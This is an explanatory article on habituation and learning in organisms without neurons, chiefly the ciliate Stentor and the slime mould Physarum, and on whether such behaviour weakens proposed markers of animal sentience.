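# Habituation, avoidance and learning in organisms without neurons, and what they show about markers of sentience

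## Sentience markers and organisms without neurons

Plants, fungi and single-celled organisms have no neurons, but some of them change their behaviour with experience. A pond-dwelling cell stops flinching at a harmless tap, and a slime mould stops avoiding a harmless bitter substance. Some experimenters report that pea seedlings learn to link one event with another, but others dispute this.

To judge whether a crab or a fish feels pain, biologists and philosophers look largely at its behaviour, such as whether it guards a wound, learns from an injury, or tolerates harm to get food. If an organism that almost nobody thinks can feel anything behaves in similar ways, the behaviour may be weaker evidence of pain than it seemed.

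### Pain, nociception and markers

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, especially experience that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as pain or pleasure. It does not require much intellect. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that a sentient animal need not reflect on its feelings or recognise feelings in others. Their review drew on more than 300 studies to advise the British government on whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives.

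Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them, whether or not anything is felt. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand back before the pain arrives, so the pain cannot cause the movement. Birch and colleagues describe severed octopus arms that still withdrew from pinches and acetic acid but not from gentle touch or seawater. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) treats pain and nociception as different phenomena and warns against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. It adds that an inability to communicate does not rule pain out.

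Many scientists use "nociception" more narrowly. IASP defines it as a neural process, a definition that UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* repeats, so under that definition a plant cannot have it, however the plant behaves. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has surveyed the evidence on invertebrate sentience, separates a strict sense, which requires identified nociceptors (sensory cells specialised for detecting harm), from a loose sense, which requires only a response to potentially damaging stimuli. Only the loose sense is useful for comparing organisms with and without nerves.

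Nobody can observe someone else's feelings, so people rely mostly on speech to learn what other people feel. For other mammals, Birch and colleagues point to shared anatomy. All mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that scientists link most closely to human experience, and birds have a structure with similar patterns of connection. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, so some scientists doubt that they feel pain. Anatomical comparison is of little help with invertebrates, because they and humans have evolved separately for more than 500 million years. Invertebrates could still have feelings, because different anatomy can support the same ability. Octopuses, for example, can see, although their eyes differ greatly from human eyes.

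Researchers turn to behaviour and argue from what humans and animals have in common. Rethink Priorities distinguishes two ways of doing this. An argument by analogy starts from a creature that surely feels pain, lists its relevant features, and concludes that another creature with the same features probably feels pain too. An inference to the best explanation starts from the behaviour. Someone who cuts a hand, cries out and later bandages it is most likely in pain, and the same explanation extends to an animal that tends a wound, unless some further fact defeats it, such as the discovery of a crude radio receiver where the animal's brain should be. Much of the disagreement about plants is over whether the lack of a nervous system also defeats the explanation. In a *Science* essay summarised by York University, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo say that a shared behaviour can count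 as evidence when its best explanation in humans involves conscious experience, a condition that plenty of human behaviour does not meet.

A sentience marker is an observable feature that researchers treat as evidence that an organism is sentient. A false positive is an organism that has the marker but is not sentient. The more common false positives are among non-sentient organisms, the weaker the evidence the marker provides. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of sentient species and 10 per cent of non-sentient species show some behaviour. Observing it then multiplies the odds of sentience by nine. If 60 per cent of non-sentient species show it, observing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

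Markers of sentience probably give false positives even in parts of animal bodies. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, mention that rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can still show simple versions of two behaviours on most lists of markers. One is associative learning, a change in behaviour that depends on two events having been paired. The other is the motivational trade-off, in which the response to a harmful stimulus varies with the value of something else the organism needs.

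### Two lists of markers

The longer of the two lists most useful here comes from Sneddon and Elwood (2014), in *Defining and Assessing Animal Pain*, and rests on two ideas. A harmful event should affect an animal's nerves, physiology and behaviour differently from a harmless one, with avoidance learning and protective behaviour to follow. It should also change the animal's motivation, so that the animal later makes different choices. Out of these ideas came 17 features, which fall into five types:

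- **Detection:** nociceptors, physiological responses to harm, and departures from normal behaviour.
- **Central wiring:** pathways to the central nervous system, and processing in the brain.
- **Protection:** moving away from the stimulus, protective behaviour, rubbing or limping or guarding, and giving the response priority over other stimuli.
- **Drugs:** receptors for painkillers, responses that painkillers reduce, self-administration of painkillers, and paying a cost to reach them.
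- **Motivation:** altered choices, learning that a cue signals relief, paying a cost to avoid the stimulus, and trade-offs with other requirements.

These features differ greatly in their value as evidence of pain. Walters (2018), in *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, holds that the detection features establish only nociception. Central processing occurs in even the simplest animals that physiologists have examined, so on its own it probably reveals little about conscious pain. The drug features are hard to interpret because people decide what counts as a painkiller from human reports, and because opioids also act on the gut, breathing and inflammation. Walters finds the motivational features the most informative, provided that the experimenter can link the aversive state to injury or the threat of it, because itch and illness also produce avoidance.

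Sneddon and Elwood scored seven groups of animals on 17 features. Mammals showed all 17, fish 16 and insects eight. They credited a group with a feature if even one species in it showed that feature. Rethink Priorities, which later built a larger table of 53 features, objects that a group could get a full score from 17 different species with one feature each. None of the seven groups consists of organisms without neurons, so the scores don't show how often the features occur in the organisms least likely to be sentient.

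Birch and colleagues had that problem in view when they drew up a shorter list. They began from seven criteria that a British working party had published in 1991, and judged the behavioural ones too easy to satisfy. A reflex like the hand on the stove would pass. So might an animal that refuses to go through a painful procedure again, since the refusal may come from sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after a strong stimulus, with no link learned between stimuli. Jellyfish and sea anemones show sensitisation, and they have nerve cells but no central nervous system. The eight replacement criteria, with the short names that Crump and colleagues later gave them, are these:

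| Criterion | Kind | What the animal must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Anatomical | Receptors sensitive to harmful stimuli |
| 2. Sensory integration | Anatomical | Brain regions that can combine information from different senses |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Anatomical | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions |
| 4. Analgesia | Pharmacological | Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anaesthetics, alter its response to harm as they would if they eased pain |
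| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Behavioural | Weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a common measure of value |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Behavioural | Tends, guards, grooms or rubs an injury in a way that suggests it represents where on the body the harm is |
| 7. Associative learning | Behavioural | Links a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, or learns new ways of avoiding harm through reinforcement |
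| 8. Analgesia preference | Behavioural and pharmacological | When injured, learns to take a painkiller or anaesthetic, learns to prefer a place that offers one, or puts getting one before needs such as food |

Birch and colleagues specify in a note to criterion 7 that habituation and sensitisation do not suffice. Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to tired effectors or dulled sensors, and it is the kind of learning for which single cells are best known. They treat all associative learning as relevant, even though humans appear to acquire simple associations unconsciously and the evidence for a link with sentience is better for harder tasks, such as learning across a gap in time between two stimuli.

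Read literally, the anatomical criteria exclude any organism without neurons, whatever experiments show. Criterion 4 is also hard to apply to these organisms, because it concerns compounds that affect the nervous system. Any case for sentience in a plant or a single cell therefore has to rest on behaviour and loose analogues of the drug tests.

Birch and colleagues grade the evidence by counting the criteria that an animal satisfies with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown if the other criteria haven't been studied, and unlikely if the animal has been shown not to meet them. Octopuses satisfy seven criteria and true crabs five. Laboratory rats would meet all eight, and jellyfish and anemones would not convincingly meet any.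 The count is a rule of thumb, since criterion 8 is compelling by itself and a non-sentient animal could easily satisfy criterion 1.

### Stentor, Physarum and Mimosa

*Stentor coeruleus* is a ciliate, a single-celled organism covered in beating hairs. This trumpet-shaped cell lives in ponds and grows to a millimetre or more, large enough to see without a microscope. Its narrow end grips a leaf or a bit of debris, and a ring of hairs around the wide end sweeps food into its mouth. A jolt makes the cell contract into a ball in roughly a hundredth of a second, and it takes much longer to stretch out again. Pressure opens channels in the cell membrane and ions flow through. If the voltage changes enough, the membrane fires an action potential, the all-or-nothing pulse also seen in neurons, which triggers the contraction. Calcium carries much of the current and also makes the fibres beneath the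 cell's surface contract.

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould, a relative of the amoebae despite its name. Its feeding stage, the plasmodium, is a single yellow cell with many nuclei that can grow to cover a dinner plate. The cell forms a network of tubes whose walls contract rhythmically, every minute or two, pushing the fluid inside back and forth. This pumping moves the cell at up to a few centimetres an hour. Receptors in the membrane detect food and repellents. Food speeds up nearby contractions and repellents slow them, which changes the flow and steers the cell. Calcium levels rise and fall with the contractions, and the fluid carries chemical signals between regions.

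*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets and drops its leaf stalks within seconds of a touch. The movement happens at the pulvini, swollen joints at the base of each leaflet and stalk. Touch sets off an action potential that travels through the leaf at a few centimetres a second. When it reaches a pulvinus, cells on one side lose potassium and chloride, water follows the ions out, and the slackened joint bends. The leaf reopens over some minutes as the cells refill. A burn or a cut also produces a slower electrical signal that spreads further. Mimosa has fast, long-distance signalling, but no organ where the signals come together. According to Rethink Priorities, plants in general regulate themselves through cells and hormones, and the effects may spread widely although the processing stays local.

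### What follows from a false positive

In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding quotes an early exchange about leaf movements recorded by Gendun Chopel, a Tibetan philosopher who died in 1951. Followers of modern science held that trees are sentient because they fold their leaves at night. Buddhists traditionally replied that leather must then be sentient too, because it shrinks near a fire. Chopel was less sure that this reply would work for the Venus flytrap.

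The argument about leather is the test to apply to *Stentor*, *Physarum* and *Mimosa*. If an organism widely thought to feel nothing satisfies a marker, then either the marker is weak, the organism may be sentient, or the marker is evidence of sentience only in animals.

Birch and colleagues have in effect already judged sensitisation a weak marker for this reason. Crump and colleagues say outright that a criterion animals can meet without a central nervous system is poorly motivated, because such animals are unlikely to be sentient. This principle is a sensible way to build a list that most scientists will accept, but it assumes what a defender of plant sentience would contest.

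Few people accept that organisms without neurons may be sentient, but Terrill and Veit (2024) discuss a recent argument that plants are possible candidates. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a system, such as a nematode worm, an investigation priority if it is not yet a serious candidate for sentience but further research could plausibly make it one, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. According to the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), plants and single-celled organisms do not qualify because credible evidence is lacking. Lakhany finds this hard to reconcile with Birch's view elsewhere in the book that reasonable people can disagree about whether all living things are conscious.

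If the marker is restricted to animals, it can still count as evidence of sentience in crabs and fish. On this view, a trade-off in a crab indicates a brain that combines different kinds of information, whereas a slime mould might produce a similar-looking trade-off through chemistry at its edges. Supporters of this view have to explain why the mechanism matters and show that the crab does use the more elaborate one.

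All of this depends on having a reason, apart from the marker itself, to believe that the organism feels nothing. The absence of most other markers may not be enough. Branding shows that researchers disagree about whether missing markers count against consciousness, and attributes the disagreement partly to how they choose markers. Researchers who look for signs of a function that consciousness performs can observe that the function is missing, but those who generalise from humans may have found only the human way of being conscious. They could make the same mistake as a person who has studied only corkscrews and concludes that an air-pump bottle opener cannot open wine.

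A single false positive would not seriously undermine the eight criteria, since Birch and colleagues regard none of them as conclusive alone. It would be a much bigger problem if an organism without neurons met several of the behavioural criteria at the level of confidence Birch's team requires for crabs. Dawkins (2022) raises the same worry about machines in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing*, objecting that simple ones could easily meet all eight criteria.

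## What habituation is, and the evidence in Stentor

Habituation does not count towards the eight criteria of Birch and colleagues, but it matters to the debate because it is the best-documented candidate for learning in an organism without neurons, and because a declining response is easy to mistake for learning. A cell that stops reacting to taps may have learned, or it may just be worn out.

### The ten hallmarks

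The standard definition of habituation, which Catharine Rankin and colleagues published in 2009 and which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes declines in response caused by motor fatigue or sensory adaptation. A muscle that has contracted many times may have no energy left to contract again (motor fatigue), and a touch receptor may lose sensitivity after repeated prodding (sensory adaptation). Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, likewise require researchers to rule out both before calling a decline learning.

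This definition mostly covers what habituation is not, so researchers rely on a list of regularities to describe it. In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer collected nine from studies of vertebrates, and researchers then found the same ones in invertebrates such as the sea snail *Aplysia*. Rankin's group made small amendments to the list in 2009 and added a tenth entry. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, the list has stayed fairly uncontroversial, although researchers have never agreed on a theory to explain it. The table follows the version in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues, 2024).

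| | Hallmark | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Habituation | The response declines with repetition and levels off |
| 2 | Spontaneous recovery | The response returns, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus |
| 3 | Potentiation | After recovery, a further series produces a faster or deeper decline |
| 4 | Frequency sensitivity | More frequent stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery |
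| 5 | Intensity sensitivity | Weaker stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline; very strong ones may produce none |
| 6 | Subliminal accumulation | Stimuli given after the response has levelled off still have an effect, such as a later recovery |
| 7 | Stimulus specificity | The decline is partly confined to the stimulus that the experimenter repeated |
| 8 | Dishabituation | A different stimulus brings back the response to the original one |
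| 9 | Habituation of dishabituation | The different stimulus loses this power if the experimenter repeats it |
| 10 | Long-term habituation | Some effects last for hours, days or weeks |

The first two entries do not distinguish learning from fatigue, since tired muscles and receptors also recover with rest. Stimulus specificity rules out motor fatigue, because an animal that ignores a tap but still jumps at a flash of light has working muscles. Intensity sensitivity is also evidence against motor fatigue, since hard work should tire a muscle sooner than light work, but habituation is slower with strong stimuli than with weak ones. The second half of frequency sensitivity is further evidence, because an exhausted muscle should need a longer rest after a rapid series of stimuli than after a slow one, but a habituated response recovers sooner after the rapid series.

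Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude. The animal that jumps at a flash has working eyes and muscles, but its touch receptors may have become less sensitive. The usual test is dishabituation. A flash should not restore a touch receptor's sensitivity, so if the animal responds to taps again after the flash, the receptor was probably working all along. The test is not conclusive, because a strong flash may cause sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness, and the animal might then react to the weak signal from a less sensitive receptor.

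### The simplest model and its limits

A model called a leaky integrator can reproduce the first two hallmarks. It works like a bucket with a hole in it: each stimulus adds water, the water leaks out between stimuli, and the fuller the bucket, the weaker the response. Let V be the level of the memory, with V = 0 in an undisturbed cell. The response to a tap is 1 − V. By the next tap, V has become aV + b, where a is the fraction of the old memory that survives until then and b is what the tap adds.

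Take a = 0.8 and b = 0.15. The first tap finds V at 0 and gets a full response of 1. V rises to 0.15, so the second response is 0.85. V then becomes 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.27, and the third response is 0.73. The next two are 0.63 and 0.56. After n taps the response stands at

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8ⁿ,

which falls quickly at first and then flattens out just above 0.25. It goes no lower because at V = 0.75 the leak between taps removes 0.15, exactly what each tap adds.

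When the taps stop, V loses a fifth of its value in each interval. After one skipped tap, a habituated cell responds to the next at 0.40. After five skipped taps it responds at 0.75, and after ten at 0.92.

The model also gets half of frequency sensitivity right. If the taps come half as often, the memory leaks for twice as long between them, and the response levels off at 0.67 instead of 0.25. But animals recover sooner from frequent stimulation, while the model recovers later because it has more memory to leak away. After the last tap, its response takes 14 of the original intervals to return to 95 per cent if the taps were frequent, and 11 if they were sparse. It gets the effect of intensity wrong too, because the response falls further if a stronger tap adds a larger b.

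In this model, if the current response is R, the next response is lower by 0.2 × (R − 0.25), so the size of the drop depends only on the current response. A cell responding at 0.75 will drop by 0.10 at the next tap, whether it is partway through its first series or has just come back from a rest. So although one leaky integrator can start a second series from a lower level, its response cannot fall faster from a given level than it did in the first series.

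John Staddon, who pioneered mathematical models of habituation in the 1990s, fixed the frequency problem by linking integrators in series, with each one's output feeding the next. Eckert and colleagues asked whether the proteins in a cell could do the same. They built their networks from two common biochemical arrangements. In negative feedback, the response builds up a memory that then suppresses it. In incoherent feedforward, the stimulus drives both the response and, separately, the memory that suppresses it. Each component was a protein that one enzyme switches on by attaching a chemical group, typically phosphate, and another switches off by removing it.

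A single arrangement of either kind habituated and recovered, but searches of its settings never produced frequency sensitivity. Two in series did better. In the clearest example, which had six proteins and 14 adjustable parameters, an evolutionary search found settings that satisfied all seven hallmarks that need only one kind of stimulus (1 to 6 and 10 in the table). With a stimulus every 25 time units, the simulated cell habituated after 25 stimuli and recovered in 2,063 time units. With a stimulus every 15 units, it habituated after 14 stimuli and recovered in 1,549 units. Tripling the strength of the stimulus raised the number needed for habituation from 14 to 40.

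The network's first stage has a memory that decays more than 20 times faster than the memory in its second stage. Frequent stimuli keep the fast memory high, so the first stage passes on a weaker signal. The slow memory then builds up less and fades sooner, so the cell recovers faster. The slow memory also explains potentiation. In one simulation, it had not fully faded when the second series of stimuli began, and the cell habituated after 10 stimuli instead of 14.

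The networks also bear on a dispute about the list itself. Some cognitive scientists, including Ruth Colwill and colleagues in 2023, object that a declining response during training measures performance rather than learning, which should show up in a later test that gives all subjects the same stimulus. In older experiments on startle in rats, that kind of test reversed the usual order, with animals trained on more frequent or weaker sounds responding more strongly afterwards. Eckert and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their model and found the usual order during training and the reverse in the later test, except for a short period just after training in the frequency test. At least in a cell-sized network, the two tests measure different stages of one process.

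All this is evidence of what is chemically possible. Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, point out that nobody has matched the abstract proteins in these networks to real pathways, and that the model lacks the three hallmarks that need a second stimulus. Still, if six interacting proteins are enough for seven of the ten hallmarks, the hallmarks alone are very weak evidence of feeling. *Engineering Basal Cognition* also describes minimal genetic circuits that engineers have designed to habituate.

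### Tapping single cells

*Stentor* benefits when it stops contracting at harmless taps, because a contracted cell cannot feed. The cell takes about a minute to stretch out again, so most experimenters tap no more than once a minute.

Modern work on habituation in Stentor starts with David Wood's experiments, published in 1969. Wood gave anchored cells long series of identical mechanical stimuli and counted how many contracted each time. The proportion fell gradually. It fell faster with weak stimuli than with strong ones, and hardly fell at all when the stimuli were strong enough. The cells became responsive again within an hour, and the decline was faster in a second series. It was also faster when stimuli came one minute apart than when they came two or three minutes apart, though Wood found little difference between the two longer intervals.

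These results were for groups of cells, and a group's response can decline gradually even if no single cell's does. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, followed the cells one at a time. They taped a dish to a steel ruler, used an electromagnet to jerk the ruler's free end once a minute, and recorded from video whether each cell contracted. For each cell, they then identified the moment when the contraction rates before and after differed most. Of 22 cells, 20 showed a statistically significant drop at that moment. The researchers searched for a second drop in the stretches before and after it and found none.

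A test that looks for steps can find them by chance in a smooth decline. When Rajan and colleagues simulated cells that habituated gradually, some appeared to step, so they could not strictly rule out gradual change on this basis. The timing of the drops is better evidence. If each cell has the same chance of switching in every minute, many cells should switch early and steadily fewer later. The real switching times fitted that pattern closely (p = 0.93, where a low figure means a poor fit), but they did not fit the simulated gradual cells (p = 0.00014). With gentler taps and another 44 cells, the data were compatible with both accounts, although switching fitted better.

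Switching cells and a leaky integrator can produce exactly the same average response. Suppose, with invented figures, that every cell starts out contracting at every tap, and that in each interval between taps it has a one-in-five chance of switching to a state in which it contracts only a quarter of the time. After n taps, 0.8ⁿ of the cells have not yet switched, and the average response of the group is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8ⁿ. A leaky integrator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.15 gives the same curve, although no cell in the group has habituated gradually. A smooth population curve is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside a cell.

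The simple two-state model does not explain how cells recover after the taps stop. While taps continued, a habituated cell had about a one-in-a-thousand chance per minute of becoming responsive again. But when Rajan and colleagues tapped cells for 30 minutes and then left them alone for 15, 90 per cent of the habituated cells recovered fully, which implies a rate more than a hundred times higher. The chance of recovery must therefore rise with the time since the last tap. The researchers compare this to a watchdog timer, a device that resets whenever a signal arrives and triggers only if the signals stop for long enough.

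The cells also habituated sooner when taps were more frequent, although they needed more taps to do it. With taps 1.2 seconds apart, they habituated within two and a half minutes, at least ten times faster than with taps a minute apart. With very strong taps, all 20 cells still switched in one step, but mostly between the fifth and tenth tap, as if several hidden changes had to happen first. When the experimenters left out an expected tap, no cell contracted, so the cells were responding to the taps themselves and not to the rhythm.

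### Where the memory sits

Rajan and Marshall consider fatigue, energy depletion and sensory adaptation unlikely explanations for habituation because habituated cells still contract in response to harder taps or light, and because repeated hard taps prevent habituation. These observations rule out fatigue, since an exhausted cell would not contract in response to light either. They are much weaker evidence against sensory adaptation, since a less sensitive touch receptor would still respond to a harder tap, and light does not act through the touch receptor.

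Wood's electrical recordings add to the problem because they show that the change is in the receptor, where sensory adaptation occurs by definition. During habituation, the action potential stays almost the same, but the receptor potential that triggers it shrinks. The receptor potential is a small voltage change at the touch-sensitive channels. The voltage at which these channels operate changes, but the cell does not appear to lose any of them.

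The strongest evidence against the idea that each channel simply wears out through its own use comes from another of Wood's experiments, which Rajan and colleagues cite. Stimulating one region of the cell's surface made the whole cell habituate, whereas simple wear would have left the channels on the untouched side responsive. Something inside the cell must carry the effect to receptors that were not stimulated and adjust them. The sudden switch in each cell also suggests coordination, because many channels have to change at roughly the same time. In an animal, biologists can test whether the sense organ or the nervous system behind it has changed. A single cell has no such division, so habituation in *Stentor* is probably best described as a cell-wide process that stores its result in the receptors.

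Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, studied the chemistry of that process. They first gave cells cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins. The treated cells habituated faster and stayed habituated longer. Such drugs tend to impair lasting memories in animals, and the researchers had expected the same in *Stentor*, according to UCSF, where the team works.

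The result makes sense if habituation inactivates receptors and recovery requires the cell to make new ones. Rajan and Marshall had already proposed such a model. A cell that cannot make proteins cannot replace its inactivated receptors, so it loses responsiveness sooner and regains it later. Wallace Marshall, the senior author, told UCSF that researchers had long equated forming a memory with making a molecule and forgetting with losing one. *Stentor* seems to do the opposite, losing working receptors as it habituates and making new ones as it forgets.

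Forming the memory seems to depend on calcium and on phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups to existing proteins. Rajan and colleagues compared proteins and gene activity during habituation and recovery, and the changes they found suggested that both were involved. Adding calcium to the water improved habituation, while drugs that block the enzymes that add or remove phosphate made it worse. One drug, KN-93, reduced the speed and extent of habituation, as it does in animals. It inhibits CaMKII, a calcium-activated enzyme that neurons use to strengthen their connections.

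The evidence for CaMKII is suggestive but not conclusive, because KN-93 also blocks voltage-gated calcium channels, and either effect could be responsible. The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, also reports a genetic experiment in which reducing the amount of one calcium-binding protein sped up habituation. That supports a role for calcium, but proteins of the same family also form the fibres that contract the cell, so a change in the contraction machinery could conceivably contribute.

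The team also found that a habituated cell can pass its habituation on to its daughter cells when it divides. A memory stored in receptors across the cell's surface would survive division because each daughter inherits part of the old membrane.

### Evidence for a second memory

Potentiation is the most puzzling hallmark of habituation in Wood's results. The cells habituate faster in a second series of taps, even though they seem to have recovered from the first and should have lost their memory of it. Either a second memory outlasted the first, or the recovery was incomplete. If it was incomplete, a single leaky integrator would still hold some memory, so the response would start lower in the second series and reach any given level in fewer taps. An experimenter who counted taps could mistake this for faster learning.

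Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, designed an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. A small piston tapped a dish of cells from below 60 times at a fixed interval, then another 60 times after a rest. The taps were one, two or three minutes apart and the rests lasted one, two, three or five hours, which makes 12 conditions. With 100 cells in each condition and 120 taps per cell, the team scored 144,000 responses.

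A cell either contracts after a tap or does not, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each cell's underlying probability of contraction. The probability follows a curve defined by where it starts, where it levels off, how many taps it takes to fall halfway, and how abruptly it falls. The curves were often abrupt when taps came a minute apart, in line with the 2023 study. At two- and three-minute intervals they were mostly gentler, so the single switch may describe habituation to frequent taps better than habituation in general.

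When taps came one minute apart, with a one-hour rest between series, a typical cell's response took 11 taps to fall halfway in the first series, though individual cells ranged from about three to 27. After the rest, the typical response started at 70 per cent of its earlier starting level and took 36 per cent fewer taps to fall halfway from this lower start. Some cells instead needed more taps than before, up to twice as many.

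The incomplete recovery seems to fit the innocent explanation. To test it, Ramdas and colleagues compared the two series at equal levels of response instead of tap by tap. They plotted how fast the response was falling against its current level, a graph they call a phase portrait. For a leaky integrator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.15, this graph is a straight line, because the drop is always 0.2 × (R − 0.25). The second series would start further down the same line. In any system with one memory, both series would follow the same curve, provided that each level of response corresponds to one level of memory, because the same response would then mean the same memory and therefore the same next step.

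The two series gave different graphs in all 12 conditions. At the same level of response, the cells were changing at different speeds, so something other than the memory that sets the response must have differed between the series. The researchers infer that this first memory builds up a second, slower one, which speeds up the next round of habituation without directly lowering the response. Longer rests weakened the effect, and after five hours it had almost disappeared.

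Two further results suggest that the memories fade separately. Conditions with similar recovery could differ in how much faster cells habituated in the second series, and across individual cells, recovery had almost no correlation with potentiation (−0.07). The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because noisy estimates for single cells would hide a real correlation. The team also reports that cells that habituated slowly in the first series sped up most in the second, and interprets this as a sign that one memory contributes to the other. But the speed-up is a ratio with the first series in the denominator, so chance alone would produce some of that pattern.

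The main argument assumes that each level of response corresponds to one level of memory. As Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge in passing, this fails if the response switches abruptly. Suppose a cell with the same leaky integrator responds fully while V is below 0.5 and weakly once V is above it. An undisturbed cell responds fully to five taps before V passes 0.5. If tapping continues until V reaches 0.75 and the next three taps are left out, V falls to 0.38. The cell looks completely recovered, but it now responds fully to only two taps, so a single memory with a threshold can produce potentiation. This problem matters most for the one-minute conditions, where single cells behaved most like switches. The more gradual curves at longer intervals are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for a second memory.

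eLife published comments from two reviewers alongside the unrevised preprint, and both accepted the main inference. One had long suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, and thought so again on first seeing the habituation curves. The reviewer changed their mind after seeing the phase portraits, because incomplete recovery would have made the two graphs overlap. The same reviewer asked why the graph for two-minute intervals and a one-hour rest had an odd shape when the graph for three-minute intervals and the same rest did not. The other reviewer thought readers would need more guidance to get from the analysis of potentiation to the conclusions.

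In reply, Ramdas and colleagues traced the odd graph to a small difference in the fitted curve, which in that condition falls steeply from the first tap. They promised to discuss it, add a visual explanation of the method, and be less definite about how potentiation decays. The odd graph shows how much the phase portraits depend on the shape of the fitted curves. The researchers suggest a more direct test, which is to interrupt a series of taps, return the response to its starting level by some other means, and see whether the cells still habituate faster when the taps resume.

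### Which hallmarks *Stentor* shows

The evidence has changed most on frequency sensitivity. In 2024 Rajan and Marshall wrote that nobody had yet shown in single cells that recovery depends on the rate of stimulation. Ramdas and colleagues have now found that it differs with the rate. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had recovered to 70 per cent of their initial response, those tapped every two minutes to 47 per cent, and those tapped every three minutes to 33 per cent. Animals also recover faster after more frequent stimulation, and a single leaky integrator cannot reproduce this pattern. But all the cells received 60 taps, so the slowest series lasted three times as long as the fastest, and the length of the training might explain part of the difference.

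The other half of the hallmark is that responses decline faster when taps are more frequent. This holds when the decline is measured in time, but not when it is measured in number of taps. Responses took about 11, 12 and 13 taps to fall halfway at the three intervals, and these differences are too small to be credible. Thompson and Spencer counted stimuli, as did Eckert and colleagues in their simulations, and by that measure only Wood's comparison of one minute with longer intervals supports this half of the hallmark.

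| Hallmark | Evidence in *Stentor* |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Shown repeatedly |
| Spontaneous recovery | Shown, though its speed varies between studies |
| Potentiation | Shown; the number of memories behind it is less certain |
| Frequency sensitivity | Decline: shown by the clock, doubtful by number of taps. Recovery: shown in one preprint |
| Intensity sensitivity | Shown |
| Subliminal accumulation | No direct test in the recent experiments |
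| Stimulus specificity | Shown between touch and light; less clear between different kinds of touch |
| Dishabituation | Not shown |
| Habituation of dishabituation | Not shown |
| Long-term habituation | Effects last for hours; no evidence for days |

The variation in recovery may reflect subliminal accumulation, the hallmark in which further stimulation deepens habituation after the response has levelled off. In the 2023 study, most habituated cells recovered fully within 15 minutes of a 30-tap series, whereas in the preprint an hour was not enough after 60 taps. The two teams used different equipment and measures of recovery, however, so only a direct comparison could settle whether the extra taps slowed recovery.

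Dishabituation is the most serious omission, because it is the usual safeguard against mistaking sensory adaptation for learning, and in *Stentor* the change does occur in the receptors. The recent experiments used only taps, so they could not have detected dishabituation. The case that *Stentor* habituates, and does not merely adapt, therefore depends heavily on Wood's finding that the effect spreads from one part of the cell to the rest. Even a complete set of hallmarks would not amount to associative learning. Samuel Gershman, the senior researcher on the preprint, has tested *Stentor* for associative learning in a separate pairing experiment, which Refractor reports.

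## Slime moulds that stop avoiding bitter and salty substances

Most habituation experiments on the slime mould *Physarum* use chemicals, and in most of these experiments the cells stop avoiding the chemical after a few days. Researchers still dispute whether the cells have learned to ignore the chemical or have simply accumulated it, since chemicals can enter the cell and stay there. Taps don't raise this problem because they leave no material behind, so when *Stentor* stops responding to taps, something in the cell itself must have changed.

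### Crossing a bitter bridge

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, gave 410 plasmodia the same daily task. Each had to crawl from one disc of oat gel to a fresh one across a 13-millimetre gel bridge. The next day the researchers moved the plasmodium, on its new disc, to a clean dish with a new bridge and more food at the far end. Cameras photographed the dishes every five minutes.

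The bridge contained quinine for 140 of the plasmodia and caffeine for 70. Both are bitter substances that *Physarum* avoids. The other 200 crossed plain gel. The doses had to repel the cells without stopping them. Quinine at 4 millimolar typically delays a plasmodium for several hours, while a higher dose makes it turn back. The caffeine dose was 1 millimolar, because the cells would not cross at 2 millimolar or more.

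Training lasted five days. On the sixth day, Boisseau and colleagues tested the trained cells with either the familiar repellent or the other one, and exposed half the controls to a repellent for the first time. All the cells then crossed plain bridges for two days before a final test on day nine. The researchers recorded how long each cell took to touch the bridge and how long it took to cross. They also measured the size and shape of the pseudopod, the extension that the cell pushes across. They calculated shape as 4π × area ÷ perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and close to 0 for a thread.

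On the first day, control cells facing plain gel touched the bridge after about an hour, spread out widely and crossed in about another hour. Cells facing quinine took two and a half hours to touch the bridge and four more to cross it, along a very narrow pseudopod. Cells facing caffeine took almost five hours to touch the bridge, but then crossed as fast as the controls.

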